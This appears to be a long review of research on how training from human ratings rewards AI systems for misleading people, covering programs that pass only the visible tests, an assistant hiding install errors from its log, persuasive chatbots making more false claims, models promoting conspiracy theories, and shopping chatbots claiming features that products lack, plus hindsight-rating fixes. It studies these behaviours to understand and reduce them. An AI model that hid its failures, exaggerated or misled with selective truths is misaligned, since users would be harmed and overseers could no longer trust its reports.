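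The flaw weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but the evaluators did approve more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors would be. They also accept the general danger, which had already appeared in a real product trained on users' thumbs-up.

The programming result is less vulnerable to this criticism. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The main weakness is that there were only ten evaluators, so the rise in errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

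### Accepted, tested and correct

A company that trains a programming assistant may want to reward it for completing tasks, but "complete" can mean that the user accepted the program, that the program passed the tests the user could see, or that it is correct. Suppose a user asks for a program that identifies leap years and tries it on 2023 and 2024. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by four passes both tests, so she accepts it, but it wrongly identifies 1900 as a leap year. She might also reject a correct program because she doesn't understand it.

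In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49). The correlation between two evaluators' verdicts was 0.63, so the two easiest tests predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did. Training a model to pass those tests was therefore a simple way to train it to win evaluators' approval.

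The resulting programs could be worse than the ones they replaced. Before training, the model's wrong program for one problem passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. After training, its program for the same problem passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator tried. A company that rewarded acceptance would have reinforced the worse program.

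The researchers also trained models on correctness, rewarding programs only if they passed every test and answers to reading questions only if they were right. Correctness rose, and false positives increased much less than under the original rewards. Evaluators of programs became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct. In the reading task, though, the reward did not depend on the quality of the argument. The explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

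Rewarding correctness removes much of the incentive to mislead, but it does not ensure that people can recognise a right answer. It also requires a way to check the work, but even 34 tests can miss an error, and many tasks have no tests.

### When the evaluator sees only a log

The evaluators in these experiments could see the whole program or passage but lacked the time to study it. When an AI system works on a computer, evaluators may not see everything it did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse what RLHF rewards in that situation. They assume that an evaluator uses what she can see to judge how likely each possible version of events is, and that her rating is the average value of those versions, weighted by likelihood. Ordinary RLHF treats this as a rating of what actually happened, so it trains the system to do whatever looks best to her.

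In their main example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and then a software package called CUDA. The evaluator reads only a log, and the assistant can run the installation so that error messages don't appear in it. If the log does not mention CUDA, either the assistant stopped after installing the driver or it hid a failure. The table follows their example, with a penalty of 1 for hiding an error and the added assumption that the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 0.1.

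| What happened | True worth | What the log shows about CUDA | Evaluator's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Success | 11 |
| Assistant stopped after the driver | 1 | Nothing | 0.4 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | Error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Nothing | 0.4 |

The rating of 0.4 is a weighted average, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5). Suppose the installation works half the time. An assistant that shows its errors has an average worth and an average rating of (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5. An assistant that hides them has a lower average worth, (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but a higher average rating, (11 + 0.4)/2 = 5.7. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant gets a better rating by making the evaluator overestimate its work.

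An evaluator would have to be very suspicious to prevent this. If she assigns probability h to a hidden failure, she rates a silent log at 1 − 6h, which stays above −4, the rating for an open failure, until h reaches 5/6. An evaluator that suspicious would also give a very low rating to an assistant that had sensibly stopped after installing the driver.

Suspicion can also lead to *overjustification*, where the assistant makes its work worse to prove that it did the work. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the evaluator dislikes long logs. RLHF trains the assistant to produce a long log anyway if she assumes that no message means it skipped the job, and to skip the job if she assumes that no message means success. Lang and colleagues prove that when no behaviour both is best and looks best to the evaluator, RLHF must produce deceptive inflation,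 overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because she would then know how often a run with a silent log has failed. But training keeps changing the assistant's behaviour, so her knowledge of it can go out of date. Rating the run after she has seen how it turned out could also help.

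### Correcting a rating for what the evaluator believed

A learner that knows what the evaluator could see, and what she concluded from it, can discount her rating. Suppose the developers also show her a complete record of a run in which the assistant stopped after installing the driver, and she rates it 1. If x is the rating she would give a hidden failure that she knew about, her rating of the silent log must satisfy 0.4 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1x, so x = −5. The learner can see the full record, so it scores a run with a hidden failure at −5 instead of 0.4, and the assistant now does better by showing its errors.

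This correction depends heavily on knowing that the evaluator's suspicion was 0.1. If the learner assumed any figure above 0.12, it would again reward hiding errors. At 0.2, for example, it would calculate x as −2, which is better than the −4 for an open failure. Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors about beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred worth, provided that knowing the beliefs exactly would be enough to determine that worth. But the limit they prove multiplies the error about beliefs by a factor that can be large. In this example, an error of 0.02 changes x by a whole point.

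Even knowing exactly what the evaluator believes may not be enough. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant turned off error messages. The evaluator's ratings therefore can't show whether she minds, and a learner could wrongly infer that she likes it. Lang and colleagues tested four cases with simulated evaluators. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in any of them. A learner given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three cases, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, and it still hid errors in the fourth.

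### Flaws that the evaluator sometimes notices

Nobody could list every possible course of events for a large program, let alone an evaluator's probability for each. Lang and Forré avoid this problem by modelling only her beliefs about certain features, such as whether a program has a security hole. Suppose the evaluator values working code at 4 and a security hole at −10. If she misses the hole in a working program, she rates it 4. If she never notices a hole in any program, her ratings contain no information about how much she minds them, and a learner could even conclude that she wants them.

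Now suppose she notices the hole in a second program with the same features and rates that program −6. A learner with data on which hole she noticed can infer that she values a hole at −6 − 4 = −10, and it scores both programs at −6. A learner that doesn't account for her beliefs has two identical sets of features with ratings of 4 and −6. Its best prediction for both is the average, −1, which implies that a hole is worth −1 − 4 = −5, half as bad as she thinks it is.

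The evaluator does not have to notice every flaw for this method to work, but the learner has to know a great deal:

- which features matter to her, and which of them each program really has
- which features she believed were present when she gave each rating
- how her rating depends on those beliefs, with no distortion from haste or a wish to please

The evaluator's beliefs must also vary enough to separate the features, so she has to notice every important kind of flaw at least sometimes. The learner must be able to recognise flaws that she misses, or it will have nothing to correct.

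Lang and Forré relax part of this by requiring only a model that *covers* the true one. Whatever the evaluator's values are, a covering model must be able to reproduce both her ratings and the true worth of the behaviour. For example, developers don't need to know whether she thinks of two kinds of security hole as one flaw or two. A model that lists them separately covers both possibilities, because it can give them the same value if she treats them alike.

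A covering model may need more varied feedback. If the evaluator only ever notices the two kinds of hole together, we cannot tell from her ratings how much she dislikes each. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. But if the feedback removes all the ambiguity, any values that fit her ratings under the covering model also give the true worth of the behaviour.

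Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large AI system, whose internal representations may already contain most of the concepts people use. To make the model miss what an evaluator would miss, developers could prompt the system to think like an evaluator or use an earlier, less capable version. They call this part of the proposal speculative. A system that writes like a typical evaluator may still internally represent the flaws an evaluator would miss.

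The simplest version applies when the evaluator lacks information rather than skill or time. Developers would train the reward model on exactly what she saw, such as the log, and later use that model to score complete records. This would not have helped with the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because the evaluators could see all the code. Developers would instead have needed to predict which mistakes a student would miss in ten minutes.

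## A chatbot selected for changing minds

A company could ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation and reward its AI system for the change. This would come closer to measuring what people think than counting clicks or approvals does. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a reward of this kind and used it to make chatbots more persuasive about politics, but the chatbots' claims also became less accurate.

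Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in the United Kingdom with 19 language models and 707 political positions. The 76,977 participants they report were 42,357 different people, many of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group instead talked with an AI system about something else, such as cats or office work. A model's effect is the difference in points between the two groups' final ratings. These ratings measure attitudes, although the paper sometimes calls the result belief change.

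### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The researchers built and used their reward model in three steps:

1. They took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each one into partial conversations, containing the first exchange, the first two, and so on.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also had to predict other things, such as the participant's next message and whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, which helped to keep it from memorising quirks of the data.
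3. In the later experiments, the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This procedure selected among the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot. The chatbot wrote all the candidate replies under the same instructions, so they differed less than they might have. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues expect that choosing among replies written under different instructions would work better.

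The table compares the reward model with other ways to make a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, with Llama models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, with GPT and Grok models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Ten times more computation in training (projected) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |

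Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that the reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9. That put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive system. The reward model helped commercial models less, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike.

The researchers also trained some Llama models to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had shifted people's views more than expected, but this had no significant effect on persuasion. OpenAI's own training made a larger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size.

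### More claims, and more false ones

The most persuasive chatbots made many checkable claims in their conversations. Each additional claim was associated with an average gain of 0.30 points. In the later British experiments, the same emphasis on facts increased support for petitions but not the number of signatures.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims made by the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The models trained to imitate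 successful conversations became about 5 points more accurate, but no more persuasive.

The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average chatbot in the study. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), while the average chatbot made 5.6, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

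False claims may have accompanied persuasion without causing it. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts and evidence. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Rewarding a chatbot for changing opinions therefore may not favour lying as such, but it does not discourage false claims either.

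The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32-point gain. The effect per claim varied between experiments, but most of the gain probably came from other features of the chosen replies.

### What remained after a month

In the first experiment, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again a month later. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The follow-up also included people who had only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o.

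| | Effect straight away (points) | Effect after a month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 200-word message | 6.1 | 3.0 |

After a month, the conversation's advantage over the message had almost disappeared. A developer who rewarded immediate change would have chosen the conversation, while one who waited the month would have found little difference between the two. The estimates for the message are imprecise, but the decline in the conversation's advantage was statistically significant.

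The reward model was not yet in use then, so the follow-up does not show whether its extra 2.32 points would have lasted. The model had learned from ratings that people gave immediately after talking to a chatbot that plainly took one side. If demand effects influenced those ratings, the model may have learned to favour replies that produce them.

### Into conspiracy theories and out of them

Ratings taken before and after a conversation reflect what the user believes, but the chatbot's reward is only the second rating minus the first, or the first minus the second if it is arguing against a claim. A chatbot that argues for a claim and moves someone from 50 to 60 earns 10 points whether the claim is true or false.

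Claims that can be checked are a better test of this problem than political positions, which are seldom simply true or false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. An AI fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

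Each person then talked with a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. The instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence, except in one experiment. The experiments had no control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found that people's beliefs hardly changed after an unrelated conversation.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for |
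|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, the size of the change in belief did not differ significantly between arguing for the theories and arguing against them. A developer who rewarded the average change in belief would therefore have had almost no reason to prefer the chatbot that corrected people. The standard version, with OpenAI's usual safeguards, argued for the theories as readily as the version without those safeguards.

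GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. If the reward had been belief in the theory, GPT-5.2 would have earned the lowest score of the four newer models.

Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In the fourth, arguing against a theory also had much more effect than arguing for it on what people said they would post online. Neither difference would show up in the average change in belief.

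Users' ratings would not have corrected the reward. In the first two experiments, people thought the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories had better arguments and gave them more new information. Costello and colleagues suggest that it seemed more cooperative because people had picked theories they already found partly credible, and the other chatbot had to challenge those theories.

### Corrections and accurate arguments

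If participants had heard arguments for a theory, the researchers told them after the conversation that the AI system might have misled them. They then talked with a second chatbot, which rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

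So the new beliefs were easy to reverse, at least when a correction tailored to each conversation came within minutes. Few people misled by a chatbot would get such a correction. Corrections of Listerine's claim about colds also worked far better in a laboratory, right after the advertisement, than among the public.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced its ability to promote the theories by about two thirds, but hardly affected its ability to argue against them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it did not try, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which explains part of the reduction.

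When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of the standard version. True statements can mislead if someone leaves out context or puts them side by side to suggest a false conclusion, which is called *paltering*. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. A developer who penalized each false claim would therefore remove some of the incentive to mislead, but a chatbot could still earn the reward by using facts selectively.

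### Predicting a change of mind from the transcript

Few users would rate their beliefs before and after every conversation, so a practical reward would have to estimate the change from the transcript, as the political reward model did. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose language models can make this estimate without special training.

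The PUPPET dataset contains conversations in which 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or how to deal with loneliness. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, either beneficial or harmful, such as making the user dependent on it. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

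Four language models then read each transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. The correlation between predicted and real changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, but its correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The root-mean-square error was 20 to 22 points. The real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been almost as accurate.

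Three of the four models had a consistent bias. GPT-4o underestimated the change by 1.3 points on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash overestimated it by 2.1 and Llama 3.1 70B by 2.8. Adding people's demographic details and personality scores did not reliably improve the estimates.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the content of a conversation alone partly predicts how far a belief will move. But the models also saw the first rating, which itself helps predict the change. A person who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, whatever the chatbot says. The correlation therefore overstates how much the models learned from the conversation.

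Detecting manipulation was even less useful for this purpose. Shen and colleagues applied several existing methods for spotting deception, manipulative tactics and unethical persuasion, and almost none of the scores correlated with the size of the change. The strongest correlation was 0.14, for a general rating of persuasiveness. Google DeepMind's evaluation also found that a model with many more manipulative cues was no more successful on public policy. Filtering out manipulative language might be worthwhile for other reasons, but it would not reliably limit how much a chatbot changes people's beliefs.

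### Training on a weak predictor

Suppose a chatbot writes 12 replies, and the predicted and real effects of those replies correlate at 0.46. If both are normally distributed, the reply with the highest prediction will on average be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean prediction. Its real effect will average 0.46 × 1.63 = 0.75 standard deviations above the mean real effect. The part of the prediction unrelated to the real effect will average about 1.45 standard deviations above its own mean. Choosing this reply makes the chatbot more persuasive, but it selects about twice as strongly for the predictor's mistakes.

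The true figures could easily be worse. The correlation of 0.46 was measured across different people discussing different subjects, while a chatbot chooses among replies to one person. Nobody can observe how that person would have responded to all 12 replies, and much of the information that helps a model predict differences between people, such as their first rating, is the same for every reply.

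*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models' judgements of which arguments change minds with people's judgements. The two agreed only slightly, scoring between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models gave too much weight to formatting and signs of credibility, and too little to emotional appeals and new content. A chatbot trained on the models' judgements could learn to add headings and cite impressive authorities, even if this persuaded no one or the authorities didn't exist.

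The transcript creates another risk because it includes what the user wrote. A predictor may treat "good point" as a sign that the user has changed her mind, even if she is only being polite. Training could then select for compliance again, producing a chatbot that is good at getting people to say they agree.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) simulates the listener instead. The simulation breaks each persuasive message into separate claims, updates a set of linked beliefs by Bayes' rule, and writes the listener's next reply. Developers could inspect such a simulation to see which claim changed which simulated belief. But if the simulated listener accepts falsehoods as real people do, a chatbot could earn its reward by making false claims.

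Rough predictions may be good enough for monitoring. Averaged over a thousand conversations, random errors of 20 points leave an uncertainty of only about 0.6 points, though a consistent bias of 2 or 3 points in the predictor would remain. A company could use the average to notice that a new version of its chatbot was moving users' beliefs much more than the old one. The company would lose this warning if it trained the chatbot on the same predictions, because the chatbot would learn to exploit their errors.

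A more accurate predictor would leave the chatbot fewer errors to exploit, but would also make the chatbot better at changing minds in whichever direction it was arguing. To reward accurate belief, a developer would also have to compare what people end up believing with what is true.

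## Shopping advice rated after the outcome is known

A developer can compare what a user believed with what is true by waiting until the user finds out. Someone who buys a television because a chatbot said it had a certain feature will discover at home whether it does, and can rate the advice then. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on *hindsight ratings*, given after the customer has seen the outcome of the decision or a simulation of it.

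A customer who rates the advice right after the conversation has not used the television yet, so she judges the advice by how well she expects the purchase to go. The chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating.

### A customer who needs an 8K television

Each simulated shop sells three products of one kind, and each product has a price and eight features. The chatbot sees the whole list, although some features are listed as not specified. The customer can't see the features, and in some versions she can't see the prices either. She has one absolute requirement. Her *true utility* is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if her purchase does not meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest product that meets the requirement, divided by the price she paid.

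One customer requires 8K resolution, a very sharp picture, and wants the cheapest television that has it.

| Television | Price | Resolution | Her utility if she buys it and B lacks 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |

The shopper chose B after the chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her it was the most affordable television with 8K, and chose C after the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended it.

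Suppose a customer hears these two answers in two different shops and says which shop served her better. If she rates them right after the conversations, she thinks the first shop found her the same feature for $428 less, so she prefers it, and training makes false claims like that shop's more likely. Under hindsight training, she first learns whether the televisions she chose have 8K. If B doesn't, she prefers the second shop, and training makes its answer more likely.

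### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define two ways to value a conversation. In simplified notation, they are:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × U(s, z)

Here s is a way the world might be, such as B having 8K, and each sum covers all the possibilities. The user's state of mind after the conversation is z, which determines what she believes and what she buys. U is how well her choice works out for her under each possibility. In the foresight value, b is the probability she gives each possibility, and in the hindsight value, P is the probability a simulator computes for it using its own information w.

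A conversation can raise both the foresight value and the hindsight value by leading the user to a better choice, but making her more optimistic about a bad choice can raise only the foresight value.

Suppose the false claim leaves the customer 95% sure that B has 8K. Buying B has a utility of 1 if it has 8K, because it would then be the cheapest suitable television, and −1 if it doesn't. The foresight value of buying B is therefore 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. If the simulator gives B only a 0.3 chance of having 8K, the hindsight value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. Buying C has a hindsight value of about 0.91, slightly below 1 because B might have been suitable and cheaper.

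The simulator must not rely on any of the chatbot's claims. If it read the conversation and treated the false claim about B as true, the lie would raise the hindsight value. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

A simulator that isn't given the chatbot's claims can make mistakes without rewarding lies. Suppose it reports the wrong outcome 20% of the time, whatever the chatbot said. It would report a good outcome to 80% of customers with a suitable television and 20% of those with an unsuitable one, so good advice would still get higher ratings on average.

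This reasoning does not cover every error, because a chatbot can benefit from the simulator's mistakes without being able to change them. If the simulator consistently overrated one brand, a chatbot could earn higher ratings by steering customers towards that brand, even if everything it said about the brand was true.

### Results with simulated customers

The language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customers and simulated the outcomes in most of the training. The chatbots were smaller Llama models, which learned from 10,000 comparisons between shops. The table gives results for one of them, Llama 2 7B. PPO trains a chatbot against a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons.

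| Training method | When the customer rated | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers who gave the first chatbot almost perfect ratings scored worse than the 0 they would have got by buying nothing. Most of the improvement remained with the smaller simulator, although it was less accurate. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

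In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how ordinary RLHF had changed the advice. They took the cheapest product in each shop, varied the information a Llama 3 8B chatbot had about the feature the customer wanted, and recorded how often the chatbot claimed that the product had that feature.

| What the chatbot's list said | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
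|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They also estimated the model's belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After RLHF, its claims depended much less on that belief. The change came more from the model no longer reporting what it knew than from confusion about the products.

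Paltering, which misleads people with true statements, also did more damage after RLHF. Other things being equal, conversations containing it had 0.49 lower utility before training and 0.89 lower utility afterwards. Claims without evidence were about as harmful as before. A fact-checker checking a conversation sentence by sentence could miss paltering, as happened with arguments for conspiracy theories. A hindsight rating can penalise it even if nobody spots it, provided the customer buys the wrong product and finds out.

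### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States and gave each of them one of ten shopping tasks. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants chose what to ask about, read answers the chatbot had generated beforehand, and decided whether to buy. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

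| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained on hindsight ratings (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings barely differed, so a company relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Once people knew the outcome, ratings of the RLHF chatbot fell by more than a point, while those of the RLHS chatbot hardly changed. Among people who used the RLHF chatbot, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

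The researchers told participants what to look for, so the fall in ratings cannot come from a change in what people wanted. A real customer might get her television home and find that she doesn't care about 8K after all. Her hindsight rating would then reflect both a corrected belief and a change in what she wants.

Participants earned a flat $1.10 and spent none of their own money, so "regret" here means returning an imaginary purchase. Everyone who used a given chatbot for a given task drew on the same prepared answers, so the study tested much less advice than you might expect from the number of participants. The study is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in quality, but weaker evidence of how large the difference would be in a real shop.

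### Truthfulness outside the shop

Liang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B only on shopping conversations, but the training also affected how it did on tests of truthfulness that had nothing to do with shopping.

| Test | Original model | After RLHF | After RLHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
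| TrustLLM, average of four tests for invented content | 44% | 43% | 50% |

HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a text contains invented content. Random guessing would be right half the time, so RLHF reduced the model's accuracy to chance on two of the three tasks. RLHS improved on the original model slightly on HaluEval and more on TrustLLM, where question-answering accuracy rose from 41% to 52%. The RLHS model also did better than the RLHF model on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

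These results suggest that training a chatbot to mislead shoppers can make it less reliable elsewhere. But recognising an invented fact is a different skill from admitting that a product lacks a feature when a sale depends on it, and a model could have either without the other.

### Beliefs that never meet an outcome

A hindsight rating can correct only the beliefs that the outcome tests. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A cost $950, option B cost $770, and both had adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told her that only A did. She bought A, and the racks would have adjusted as promised. She had no way to learn that she could have saved $180, so she had no reason to give a lower rating.

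Liang and colleagues also tried a version in which the customer learns everything about all three products, which would have exposed this mistake. Real customers usually know about the dishwasher they bought but little about the others.

Customers who buy nothing learn even less, and in the human study they received no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot wrongly says that none of the televisions has 8K, the customer leaves with a false belief and may be grateful for what seems like honesty. Her utility is 0 when it could have been 1, but a hindsight rating would not show the difference. Williams and colleagues' travel chatbot similarly avoided failed bookings by learning to talk simulated users out of their trips.

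People may also be content with a choice that someone steered them into. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), far more people chose randomly selected e-books when chatbots promoted them than when people used ordinary search results. Participants could then keep the book or take $1. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that this choice showed no significant decline in how much people valued the book they got. But people will keep any book they value at more than a dollar, including one they would not have chosen without the chatbot.

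Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude show a similar gap. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude, but much less often when they had acted on its advice or adopted its value judgements in ways that conflicted with their own values. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the researchers often identified the second kind of case by signs of regret. Still, users were apparently happy with their false beliefs, and asking them again later would help only if they had since found out that the beliefs were wrong.

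### Simulated customers

The feedback that trained the chatbots came from a language model, so its value depends on how closely that model's judgements match people's. Liang and colleagues checked this on ten scenarios from the training set, with 30 participants for each. The model's shop preference matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

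That is reassuring for this shop, where the customer has one clear requirement and either gets it or doesn't. But there were only ten scenarios, and a majority vote leaves out the people who disagreed. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cautions that simulated users don't reliably represent people in general. A simulated customer may also notice a broken promise more quickly than a real customer, who might forget exactly what the chatbot said.

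### Outcomes that come late or mislead

Some advice takes decades to prove good or bad. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds that followed the same imaginary index but charged different fees. For any given amount invested, one fund was better however the index moved. The share of people who chose the better fund rose by 23.6 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by 29.3 points when a chatbot promoted the worse one.

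Suppose that after fees, and before any change in the index, the worse fund leaves an investor with $89.10 of every $100 and the better one leaves $91.20. If the index doubles, the funds pay out $178.20 and $182.40, and customers of both will probably be pleased. If it halves, both groups will be disappointed. Few people would notice the $2.10 difference between the funds, so a hindsight rating would mostly follow the index, which has nothing to do with the quality of the advice.

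Liang and colleagues prove that a hindsight evaluation gets closer to an interaction's full value as the user sees more of what follows. But if the user gives each month 0.99 times the weight of the one before, seeing the first year still leaves out up to 0.99¹², or about 89%, of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice. An early rating is therefore enough for faults that show up quickly, such as a television with the wrong resolution, but not for advice about a pension, where the results come much later.

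A rating given weeks after the advice also reflects whatever else has happened since. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. A developer who rewarded advice that people followed would have counted these conversations as a success, while one who rewarded later well-being would have found no advantage over talking about hobbies. Using later well-being would also have required very many users to tell good advice from bad.

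Measuring later can still keep a temporary benefit out of the reward. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that chatbots that sought a relationship with users improved users' mood by about 2.5 points more than chatbots that avoided one. This benefit shrank over a month of conversations, and the relationship-seeking chatbots did not improve users' psychosocial health.

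People can also misread an outcome. Listerine's customers credited the mouthwash when their colds ended. If an AI system reports on its own work, it may also learn to improve the report instead of the work. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant kept error messages out of its log.

### Delayed feedback in real products

Shopping systems often measure nothing after the purchase. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trains an agent that recommends a list of products, and rewards it according to how high it ranked the one the customer bought. The reward is 1 for first place, about 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The formula has no term for what happens after the purchase, so a television the customer returns counts as much as one she keeps.

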